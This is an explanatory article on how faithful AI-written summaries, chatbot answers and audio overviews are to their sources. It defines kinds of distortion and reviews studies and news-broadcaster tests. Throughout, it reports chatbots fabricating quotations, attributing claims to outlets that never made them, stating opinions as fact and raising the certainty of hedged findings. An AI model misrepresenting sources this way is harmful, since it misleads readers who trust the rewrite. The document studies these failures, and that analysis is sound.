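# How faithful AI summaries, chat explanations and audio overviews are to their sources

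## What it means for a rewrite to be faithful

Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are programs that generate text in response to instructions. Many people use them to turn a document (the source) into something shorter or easier (a rewrite), such as a summary, a chat in which they can ask questions, or a podcast in which two synthetic hosts discuss the contents. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rewrite conveys the source's claims with the same certainty, scope, emphasis and attribution. A rewrite can fall short on any of these even when every sentence sounds right, and someone who has not read the source is unlikely to notice.

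The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people get news from a chatbot each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Across 45 markets, 42% of these users asked follow-up questions, 34% asked for summaries and 30% wanted the news made easier to understand. In 27 of the markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often click through to the original story. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones could be higher or lower.

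Converting news from one format to another was still a marginal use in the survey. Podcasts have instead developed around products such as Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents a user uploads. NotebookLM added podcasts, which Google calls Audio Overviews, in September 2024, according to *AI-generated podcasts* (2025), and companies such as ElevenLabs offer something similar. In its help page *Generate Audio Overview in NotebookLM*, Google promises "an objective reflection of your source content" but also warns that the audio may contain inaccuracies. In July 2026, Google vice-president Woodward (2026) announced in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* that the product had a new name and more than 30 million users. That number includes users who don't make podcasts.

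### Faithful to the source, true of the world

A statement is factual if it is true of the world, whatever the source contains. Researchers have often confused factuality with faithfulness. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) attributes the confusion to differences in what researchers take as "the fact". Some check a summary against world knowledge, while others check it against the source document, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness.

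The word "hallucination" has the same problem. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to state which "world" counts as true, what part of it the model has access to, and how to resolve conflicts between sources of information. In their example of a news summary, the article is the single source of truth and no outside knowledge may override it.

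*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a test for whether a sentence is faithful to its source. A sentence passes if an ordinary hearer would agree with it when "According to the source" is put in front. The test allows sentences that the source implies but doesn't state. In the paper's example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. "George Harrison was 25 years old when the album came out" passes because the dates imply his age, even though the paragraph doesn't give it.

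A statement can be true and still be unfaithful to its source. Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, describe a podcast that NotebookLM made from "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The hosts mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. That is correct in hindsight, but Dutta and colleagues class the remark as unfaithful because ChatGPT did not exist in 2017 and the paper does not mention it. A listener who wanted to know what the researchers foresaw would come away with a wrong idea, and nothing in the podcast would let them separate the paper's claims from the hosts' additions.

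A statement can also be faithful to its source and false. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that says water has a smell. A summary that repeats the claim is faithful, though wrong, while one that calls water odourless is correct but unfaithful. *HalluLens* (2025) describes tests in which models given passages that contradicted common knowledge often answered from common knowledge instead. A silent correction of this kind removes the error that a fact-checker, or a lawyer reading the other side's brief, was looking for.

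Real sources seldom contain glaring errors, but medical abstracts often contain what researchers call spin, wording that makes a treatment look better than the results support. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, had 22 models simplify 30 cancer trial abstracts with spin for lay readers, along with 30 matching versions from which earlier researchers had removed it. None of the models was newer than the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Three of them then rated how beneficial each treatment seemed from the simplified text alone, and they gave higher ratings when the original had spin. This shows that the slant carried over into the simplified versions, though ratings by models don't directly show how patients would read them.

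Whether those summaries were unfaithful depends on which part of the abstract they are compared with. One abstract with spin concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B", but reports a hazard ratio with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. That range includes 1, the value for no difference, so the trial had not shown an advantage for either drug. It had not established that A was at least as good, either. A summary that repeats only the conclusion is faithful to the authors' opinion but omits the figures that undercut it. Writing "The authors conclude that A is at least as effective as B" makes the statement true as well as faithful, but doesn't make the conclusion sound. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other checks. That seems right, because although a faithful rewrite of a bad paper will mislead, the remedy is a better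 paper or a separate warning.

### Five kinds of departure

An invented example makes it easier to see what can go wrong. Suppose the whole source reads:

> In 84 adults with mild asthma, drug X was associated with fewer night-time symptoms over eight weeks. The authors say it may help some patients. Six participants stopped because of headaches.

Each rewrite below has one fault. Where the table gives only one sentence, the other stays as it was.

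| Fault | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | In 84 adults with mild asthma, drug X, **which relaxes the muscles around the airways**, was associated with fewer night-time symptoms over eight weeks. |
| Raised certainty | The authors say it **will** help some patients; six participants stopped because of headaches. |
| Widened scope | In **people with asthma**, drug X was associated with fewer night-time symptoms over eight weeks. |
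| Changed emphasis | **Six of 84 adults with mild asthma stopped because of headaches** in an eight-week study of drug X. The drug was also associated with fewer night-time symptoms, and the authors say it may help some patients. |
| Lost attribution | **It may help** some patients; six participants stopped because of headaches. |

An unsupported addition is content that the source neither contains nor implies. The muscle-relaxing effect is an unsupported addition even if it is real. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call material from outside the document an extrinsic hallucination. They call a misuse of the document's own material an intrinsic hallucination, as when a summary turns a candidate for mayor into a former mayor. Both kinds add something that the source does not support.

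Scope means the people, conditions and times to which a claim applies. In the table it grows from 84 adults with a mild form of the disease to everyone who has asthma. Framing is the selection, order and wording that favour one reading of the same facts. In the rewrite with the changed emphasis, every fact comes from the source, but a reader would take it for a report about side effects. Attribution loss means presenting a named person's claim as plain fact or as the publisher's own view. Without "the authors say", readers aren't told that the people who ran the study are the ones who think the drug promising.

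A check for one of these faults can miss the others. The sentence with "will" invents no facts, keeps "some patients" and still credits the authors. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) study this fault on its own in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They define certainty distortion as any change, up or down, in expressed certainty, which is how sure a text sounds about a claim. In one of their examples, a radiology report offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. A paraphrase by Qwen3 8B, a small open model, stated that the disease was the cause. The patient may well have had the disease, but the report had left the question open, and a clinician who relied on the paraphrase might have stopped looking for other causes.

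Definitions that focus on false statements handle hedged claims badly. Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim. Yet their definition of hallucination covers a hedged claim only if it can turn out false. "X is 70% likely" meets that condition, but "may help some patients" contains no such figure.

These categories sometimes overlap. Belem and colleagues list phrases such as "according to" among the markers of certainty, alongside "may" and "suggest", so deleting "the authors say" can both remove the attribution and raise the certainty. Changing "was associated with" to "reduced" adds new content, because it replaces a correlation with a cause, and also makes the claim sound more certain.

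One short sentence can contain all five faults:

> Drug X, a new inhaler, helps people with asthma sleep through the night.

The source doesn't mention an inhaler or any measure of sleep. The rewrite also changes "may help" to "helps" and "some patients" to people with asthma in general. It no longer attributes the claim to the authors, and it omits the headaches, so only the good news is left. If an editor checked the sentence for invented facts and cut it to "Drug X helps people with asthma at night," that would remove the additions but leave the other four faults.

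### What a summary may leave out

The missing headaches are hard to judge because a summary has to leave things out. If every omission were a fault, only a copy would be faithful. But if faithfulness depended only on whether the included sentences were accurate, a summary could pass by saying only that "Drug X was associated with fewer night-time symptoms in 84 adults with mild asthma over eight weeks", which is accurate but omits the reason six people stopped.

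A workable rule is that an omission is a fault when it changes what a reader would conclude. Leaving out the number 84 probably makes little difference to a patient who wants the gist, but a doctor weighing the evidence would want it. Leaving out "over eight weeks" matters more for a long-term condition like asthma, because a patient might expect relief to last for years. Leaving out the headaches matters to almost anyone thinking of taking the drug. Applying the rule therefore requires deciding who the reader is, and careful people can disagree about that.

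Omissions are also hard to find because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, a missing qualification, unlike an invented claim, leaves no words on the page to check. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding gaps in model-written summaries of hospital records, estimates how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence of the record, based on summaries that clinicians wrote in the past. It then checks whether the model's summary states the sentence's content directly, reflects it indirectly, or lacks it. A gap counts when the sentence belongs in the summary and is missing. Past practice is a sensible stand-in for what readers need, although it would miss anything that clinicians habitually leave out.

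In news, distortion tends to be subtle. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examined previews of news stories and found that misleading headlines mostly kept to the topic of the full story but shifted its perspective or implication. The main cause was missing background, and none of these previews needed a false statement to mislead.

Coverage, meaning how much of the source's important content appears in the rewrite, is therefore separate from the accuracy of each sentence. Dutta and colleagues score the two separately in podcasts, and one model they tested did about as well as the others on faithfulness but far worse on coverage.

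### Explanations added for a lay reader

A rewrite of the asthma study might begin with the sentence "Asthma is a condition in which the airways swell and narrow." The study doesn't contain that sentence, but a patient may need it to follow the rest.

Maynez and colleagues defend additions like this. They argue that people naturally draw on what they already know when they summarise a text, and that a good summary reflects an understanding of its audience. The BBC journalists whose one-sentence summaries they studied often added true details that were not in the article. They hold that additions "are acceptable if they lead to better summaries", provided the result is factual given the document and the background knowledge behind it. They acknowledge that researchers have reached no consensus on this.

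Medical writers add even more freely. In *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025), annotators reviewed 200 human-written plain-language summaries of systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They classed 44% of the sentences as explanations that went beyond simplifying the abstract, and they could not verify two-thirds of those sentences against it. The sample consisted of the most readable summaries, so the share may be lower elsewhere. But under a rule against all additions, much careful expert work would count as unfaithful.

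Those experts had also written the abstracts and knew the reviews behind them. A model that adds a sentence has no such background, and early models' additions were often wrong. Maynez and colleagues defended the use of outside material, but found that more than 90% of it in their systems' summaries was wrong, though those systems date from 2020 or before. *FactPICO* (2024) compared three models' plain-language summaries of clinical trials and found more false additions from GPT-4 and Llama-2 than from Alpaca, a weaker model. Better models have long since replaced all of these, but a reader still cannot tell which sentences were added and which came from the source, and will tend to credit both to the source.

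Professional annotators also disagree about additions. Bao and colleagues had their annotators label an addition "benign" if world knowledge or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it, and "questionable" if people would judge it differently. The annotators agreed fairly well on the clear cases, but noticeably less once the borderline labels were included.

It helps to ask whether an addition explains a term in the source or makes a claim about the drug. The definition of asthma explains a term and doesn't change what the reader believes about drug X. The clause about relaxing muscles is a claim about drug X itself, and a reader would naturally suppose that the study had established it. An analogy meant to explain can also end up making a claim. "Asthma can feel like breathing through a straw" describes the illness, but "Drug X works like a night watchman for the lungs" suggests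 that the drug prevents attacks, which the study did not test. The scoring method developed by You and Guo makes a similar division. It checks simplified sentences against the abstract, and explanations against the abstract together with medical textbooks and reference works.

Strictly, even the definition of asthma is an unsupported addition. It seems better to record it as one and then ask whether it is true, whether it changes what the reader would conclude about the source's claims, and whether the reader can tell where it came from. The user's request also matters. In NotebookLM's Critique format, the hosts evaluate the user's document, so a person who picks it has asked for opinions the document does not contain. Dutta and colleagues don't report that anyone asked for the ChatGPT remark, but a host could have made it harmless by adding that ChatGPT came out five years after the paper.

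## Unsupported additions and lost attribution

### How a model comes to add content

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the source, the instructions and what it has written so far. The calculation also uses the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned from its training text. Because the source and the training both affect the same probabilities, the finished sentence doesn't show which of them a detail came from.

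A chatbot can repeat what it learned in training even when its source contradicts it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, describes a test in which journalists graded chatbots' answers to questions about the news. In May 2025, five weeks after Pope Francis died, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the pope was, and it named Francis. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors from the same test, notes that the page ChatGPT cited had the right answer. Microsoft's Copilot called Francis the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same reply. Twelve years of text about Pope Francis may have influenced the answers more than one up-to-date page did, though the journalists saw only the answers and couldn't confirm the cause.

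A model may also add material that is missing from the source to make its writing more fluent. A document can mention two events without explaining how they relate, but a paragraph about them reads more smoothly with a "because" in between. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked Copilot whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer implied that the controversy had caused Musk's resignation as an adviser to President Trump. Articles also often begin by identifying the kind of document they discuss and end with a verdict, and a model that has learned this pattern may follow it even when the source contains no basis for either. ChatGPT finished an answer for Radio France about Trump's tariffs by mentioning "exaggerated figures and a controversial calculation method", and cited no source for that conclusion.

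Training may also encourage guessing. The EBU and BBC quote OpenAI researchers who argue that training and evaluation "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". The chatbots in the EBU and BBC test refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in a smaller BBC test six months earlier. The researchers' argument applies less to summaries than to answers from memory, because a model that has the whole document doesn't need to guess what is in it. It applies more directly when a user asks a question that the document doesn't cover, and the correct reply is that the answer isn't there.

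### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

Some additions contradict the source, while others are about things the source doesn't mention. In a response to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, Gemini wrote that Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "certain goods, including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking, so a reader could find the error by opening the page. In a response to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, ChatGPT wrote that Trump had often used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs, and attributed this to RTBF, which had used neither word. To catch this error, a reader has to check everything ChatGPT cited and find no support for the claim, which takes longer and leaves more room for doubt.

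*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found both kinds in summaries of reports on mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery in stroke patients. Hallucination rates were 23–25%. About 45% of the errors were about which side of the body the vessel was on, and another 31% were about which vessel the doctors had reopened. Naming the wrong side contradicts the report. One model also described the pericallosal artery, a vessel in the brain, which the report had never mentioned. The researchers suspect that models combine sides and vessel names wrongly because radiology reports repeat them so often and the names have so many variants. That would be another case of learned patterns displacing the supplied text. These were small open models, and the largest current ones may handle such reports better.

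Checking only for contradictions with the source will miss some serious errors. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, about the alleged Musk salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". It had only failed to find a report, but it attributed a denial to the broadcaster, an error that can occur even if nothing on the site contradicts the claim.

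### How often summaries contain additions

Vectara, a company that sells AI search and error-detection software, has ranked models since 2023 by how often their summaries depart from the source. By late 2025 the top models on its leaderboard had similar scores, so it launched a harder version with more than 7,700 articles instead of 1,000, on subjects such as law, medicine, sport and finance. The articles are up to 32,000 tokens long, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals.

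Each model is asked to summarise an article in no more than a fifth of its length, using only the information given. The prompt adds, "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." A second program, also from Vectara, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count against a model, but Vectara reports how often each model answers, because a model could improve its rate by declining to summarise difficult articles.

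At the launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, or about one summary in 30. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model that Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%, or about one in seven. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which these figures don't cover.

Surprisingly, the models with rates above 10% are ones that reason at length before they answer. Vectara offers no explanation. These models may draw conclusions as they work through an article and put some of them in the summary, even though the prompt forbids inference. If so, some of the flagged content could be sound, because the leaderboard's instructions are stricter than the "according to the source" test, which accepts whatever a source implies. Longer summaries could also contribute, since they leave more room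 for error.

The rates on the new leaderboard are much higher than those on the old one, which Vectara attributes to the harder articles. The same models had higher rates on longer and more complex articles, so the increase doesn't show that models got worse. A company that tests a model on short news stories should expect more errors when staff give it contracts or manuals. Vectara keeps the articles private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking the grades. Vectara sells the grading program and a tool for correcting the errors.

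Medical studies report an even wider range. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study medical summaries, gives hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of such a gap can come from whether a study counts sentences or whole summaries. If 1.5% of sentences contain an addition, each summary has 20 sentences, and the errors fall at random, about 26% of summaries will contain at least one. A hospital could quote either figure for the same software, so a rate is hard to interpret unless its unit is stated.

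A count of additions also doesn't measure what a summary left out. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) assessed correctness and completeness separately. Handoff notes tell the next doctor what they need to know about a patient. Clinicians rated notes written by a model and by physicians from 1 to 5 on these and other criteria.

| | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
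|---|---|---|
| Correctness, average score | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Correctness, share of ratings with top marks | 65% | 91% |
| Completeness, average score | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Completeness, share of ratings with top marks | 25% | 45% |

Both the model and the physicians scored lower on completeness than on correctness, but the model trailed the physicians by less on completeness. An evaluation that looked only for missing information would therefore have made the model seem nearly as good as a doctor. The model's notes also scored lower on patient safety, averaging 4.06 against the physicians' 4.50. These are ratings rather than error counts, so they don't show how many false statements a typical note contained.

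*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 medical studies in which only one analysed the risks to patients from a model's errors. Only two tested the model on data from outside the institutions that had developed it, so a low error rate on one hospital's records may not hold at another.

### Chat answers about a set of documents

People also load whole folders of documents into a chatbot and ask questions about them. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested this on a task a reporter might face. They collected 300 documents about the attempts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. In July and August 2025 they put five questions to ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM's chat. The questions ranged from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one about the arguments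 in a single court case, which asked for a point-by-point answer with page numbers for the testimony.

The researchers asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave 10 answers, while the other two tools gave 15 each. One researcher checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence and found at least one unsupported statement in 12 of them (30%).

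| Tool | Answers | Answers with an unsupported statement | Average number in those answers | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 | 6 |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 | 24 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 | 6 |

In one place the paper swaps the counts for two of the tools, giving Gemini 10 answers and ChatGPT 15, but the figure for both tools is 40% either way. The table uses the counts from the paper's description of its method, which also fit its other figures. They imply 36 unsupported statements in total, and the five that the paper rates "alarming" are 14% of 36, as it reports.

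ChatGPT and Gemini had the same share of faulty answers, but the implied totals show that two-thirds of all the unsupported statements came from Gemini. ChatGPT averaged 0.6 unsupported statements per answer, closer to NotebookLM's 0.4 than to Gemini's 1.6, although ChatGPT was never tested on the full set of documents.

Hagar and colleagues argue that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the question, and attribute NotebookLM's advantage to the citations it attaches to its answers, but forty answers are too few to support so firm a conclusion. If Gemini and NotebookLM were equally reliable, a gap as wide as six faulty answers to two would turn up by chance about one time in five. The tools also handled documents differently, with Gemini taking in all of them at once and the other two retrieving passages from them. The researchers call their findings directional and say that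 the sample can't establish precise error rates.

Most of the errors were interpretations with no basis in the documents. The tools described an article as "written for a general audience" and a court filing as "intended for legal practitioners", though neither text indicated this. They also presented a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as fact. In the more serious cases, the interpretation changed the story. One ChatGPT answer presented a ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, a motive the cited document didn't mention.

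The paper sums this up by saying that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations". That is slightly overstated, because several of the errors contained fabricated quotations, which are invented facts. But it still leads to useful advice. Reporters usually check names, dates and numbers, and most of these errors would survive that check. Reporters would also need to check whether a document makes the argument that an answer attributes to it.

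One of the five questions accounts for half of ChatGPT's faulty answers and half of Gemini's. It asked for the similarities and differences between a court ruling and a *Washington Post* article about the case, and both tools made unsupported statements in response no matter how many documents they had. A ruling and a news story differ mainly in purpose and readership, so the comparison may have prompted the descriptions that the researchers counted as errors. A question with an answer in the text would probably have produced fewer errors.

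The results also depend on one annotator's judgement. Professional annotators often disagree about borderline additions, such as calling a newspaper article "written for a general audience", which most readers would think true and harmless. The annotator rated about a third of the 36 statements as mild, the category for questionable but superficial details, and a more lenient reader might have accepted many of those. Presenting a senator's opinion as fact is harder to excuse, because it affects what a reader believes about TikTok.

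### Sourcing and accuracy in news answers

Such errors matter particularly to news publishers because they can appear under the publishers' names. In December 2024 the BBC complained that one of Apple's AI summaries of iPhone news alerts, shown under the BBC's name, contained the false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the following month.

The EBU and BBC's test was much larger than the TikTok study. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The chatbots chose their own sources from the web, so the test didn't measure how well they summarise a document supplied by a user.

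Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20%. An answer has a sourcing fault when the reader can't trace a claim to a page that supports it, and an accuracy fault when a claim is wrong or misrepresents a page that the answer cites. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini whether Türkiye was in the EU, Gemini replied that the answer was too widely known to need a link. Leaving out the link is a sourcing fault even when the answer is right. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. It had correctly reported a CBC article from 2023, but the article was out of date by 2025, so the answer was wrong even though it matched its source.

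The 31% combines missing links with claims that the linked pages don't contain, so it isn't a rate of unsupported additions. It also depends heavily on Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%. The rate of accuracy problems hardly varied, staying between 18% and 22% for all four chatbots, so someone who chose a chatbot for its better links would have got about as many factual errors.

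The test's design may have made Gemini look worse, because each question began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible". Gemini made wrong or uncheckable claims about its sources in 54% of its answers, while no other chatbot did so in more than 4%. When CBC asked about the causes of the Los Angeles fires, Gemini introduced its points with "according to CBC News" and then listed five sources, none of them from CBC. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have been responding to the request by naming the publisher without using its sources. People who don't ask for a particular publisher might see this less often. But 42% of Gemini's answers also lacked a direct link to any source, which would leave any user unable to check them.

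Direct quotations are easier to judge because their wording can be checked against the source. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as objecting to "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation". The leader had said "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". The meaning is close enough for a paraphrase, but readers expect quotation marks to contain the speaker's own words, and "savage" is angrier than "drastic". Two other quotations in the same answer appeared to be invented.

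In the BBC's own share of the test, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in its earlier round in December 2024. This comparison is uncertain because the samples were small, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, and the BBC had moved from paid to free versions of some of the chatbots. ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy. Comparisons between broadcasters are even less reliable. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one organisation to 67% at another, and some of that spread probably comes from differences in how strictly journalists graded.

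Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still repeating these figures in July 2026, more than a year after the broadcasters had collected the answers. The figures describe products that companies have since updated several times. For a more recent test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. Like the broadcasters, Full Fact tested answers to questions rather than summaries of a given text, so the result suggests that attribution is still a weak point but doesn't show how often a rewrite loses it.

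### Whose opinion it is

An AI answer can repeat an opinion accurately without saying whose it is. When Radio-Canada asked how Trump had calculated the tariffs, Copilot replied that they were "equivalent to those applied by its trading partners". This was the White House's explanation of its own policy, and several economists had disputed it, but Copilot did not attribute it to the government. A check for invented content might well have passed the answer, because every word of the claim could have come from a source.

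Compression probably contributes to the loss of attribution. A phrase such as "the White House says" takes up space and adds nothing about the topic itself, so it is easy to cut from a short summary. The loss can be worse when a model combines several sources. Perplexity told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that Ukraine couldn't join NATO during a war, and also that possible NATO membership had been a reason for the invasion. These positions came from opposing sides in the war, but without attribution they read like a single neutral explanation.

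In the broadcasters' test, 6% of answers had significant problems with separating opinion from fact. That is low compared with the figures for sourcing and accuracy, but a question about where the World Cup will take place gives a chatbot little opportunity to present opinion as fact. The rate would probably be higher for documents that are mostly argument, such as the court filings and hearings in the TikTok collection.

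AI assistants sometimes attribute an opinion to the wrong source. Copilot credited ZDF with an analysis showing that climate change had raised the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London, whose work ZDF had reported. Gemini listed SVT among the "critics" of Hungary's leader Viktor Orbán, which can seriously damage a broadcaster with a duty of impartiality. Even a correct label can leave out important information. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" in an answer about why Ukraine's president doesn't wear suits, without mentioning that the commentator was a cousin of the US vice-president, JD Vance.

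The phrase "is seen as" is harder to judge. Hagar and colleagues noticed that the tools sometimes hedged with it without specifying who held the view. Suppose one senator says at a hearing, "TikTok is dangerous," and a witness disagrees. A summary that states "TikTok is dangerous" has plainly lost the attribution. "TikTok is seen as dangerous" is more careful, since it marks the statement as an opinion without endorsing it. It is also literally true, because at least one person sees TikTok that way.

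The EBU's toolkit has one category for opinions not clearly marked as opinions and another for attribution so vague that it harms the answer. "Is seen as dangerous" seems to belong in the second, but the toolkit puts a very similar phrase in the first. Copilot had told the Czech broadcaster ČRo that NATO membership "is considered an effective defense against external threats", when the source was an interview with one politician, Alexandr Vondra. ČRo's journalist objected that Copilot had turned an interviewee's words into facts. The first half of the same sentence praised NATO's security guarantees without a hedge, which may explain the classification, but readers may also not notice "is considered" as a warning.

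The stronger objection is that "is seen as dangerous" implies that many people, or at least many who know about the subject, think TikTok is dangerous. The hearing supports neither reading, since one senator expressed the view and a witness rejected it. The summary therefore adds an unsupported claim about public opinion as well as omitting the senator's name.

The same words would be more accurate for some other sources. If the hearing's official report states that TikTok "is widely seen as dangerous", a summary that repeats this is faithful, even if the phrase is vague. If most of the committee called the app dangerous, "is seen as dangerous" still leaves out who they were but doesn't much exaggerate their number. A reader may also understand whose view it is if the phrase follows a sentence about the senator's speech. It therefore makes sense to check, for any such phrase, whether the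 reader can tell from the rewrite who holds the view and whether the wording suggests more support for it than the source reports.

"Critics argue" and "experts say" need the same scrutiny. They narrow the group a little, but a reader still can't tell whether the critics are economists, rival companies or a single senator. Identifying the speaker needn't make a summary longer. "One senator called TikTok dangerous" and "TikTok is seen as dangerous" both have five words.

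## Changes in how certain a claim sounds

Belem and colleagues tested how often models change the certainty of a text when they rewrite it. In one case, researchers had written that the influence of peers and of a medical specialty's culture "appears to be" significant in decisions about antibiotics. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote that the decision "is heavily influenced" by them, so a doctor who read only that version couldn't tell that the researchers had been cautious.

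### What expressed certainty means

Writers lower expressed certainty with hedges such as "may", "appears" and "suggests", and raise it with boosters such as "clearly" and "proves". Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, distinguishes expressed certainty from how well the evidence supports a claim and how widely other researchers accept it. Evidence and acceptance can both change after publication, while the paper's wording stays the same. In the invented asthma study example, if a later trial proves that drug X works, a summary saying the drug "will help" becomes true but is still unfaithful to the original study.

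A paper's wording can also convey a different level of certainty than its statistics. *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* (Shao and Sourati, 2025) distinguishes the uncertainty in a confidence interval from the uncertainty expressed in a paper's language. It found that the latter varies by field, year of publication and country, so "suggests" may signal more doubt in one field than in another.

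A summary should convey the researchers' confidence in their claims. Even a well-calibrated model, whose confidence in its own answers matches how often they are right, could delete the researchers' hedges. A model may also have to put a source's number into words, such as "unlikely" for a 15% risk. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions and had them choose from seven phrases, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when shown the same numbers again, but stronger phrases didn't reliably go with higher probabilities.

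Certainty and scope can change separately, as they did in the asthma example, but some phrases affect both. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) treats "mainly observed for" as a sign of uncertainty, but the phrase also limits where a finding applies.

Counting hedges is a poor way to measure how certain a claim sounds. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021), trained annotators rated how certain scientific findings sounded, and the number of hedges correlated only moderately with their ratings (r = 0.55). The sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contains no hedge from the paper's list but expresses strong doubt. Findings sounded much less certain when the doubt was about whether something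 happens at all, but only slightly less certain when it was about a quantity, as in "approximately 250 individuals".

### Comparing a source with its rewrite

Belem and colleagues start from an imagined score, c, for the certainty a text expresses, between 0 and 1. The change between a source and its rewrite is then:

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain, and a negative δ means it sounds less certain. Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. The researchers also report increases and decreases separately, because a model that made both equally often would look unbiased on average while changing many individual claims.

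δ is hard to estimate. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to score one text at a time, but these scores bunch near the top of the scale. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" the liver was important in a disease, and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly.

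This LLM judge, a model prompted to grade another model's output, sees the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is which. It writes out its reasoning and picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. Because models often favour a text for its position, the researchers repeat each comparison with the order reversed. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, they keep the weaker one. If the answers conflict, they count the pair as a tie. When models rewrote findings as news, the answers conflicted for 10–18% of pairs.

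To check the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, against people, the researchers had 129 annotators compare 240 pairs in the same way, with 20 pairs each. The annotators agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The rank correlation between an annotator's answers and the average answer of the others was 0.34 on average, compared with 0.47 for the judge. The judge therefore tracked the group's view better than a typical annotator did, but because the annotators agreed so weakly, a verdict on any single pair deserves little trust.

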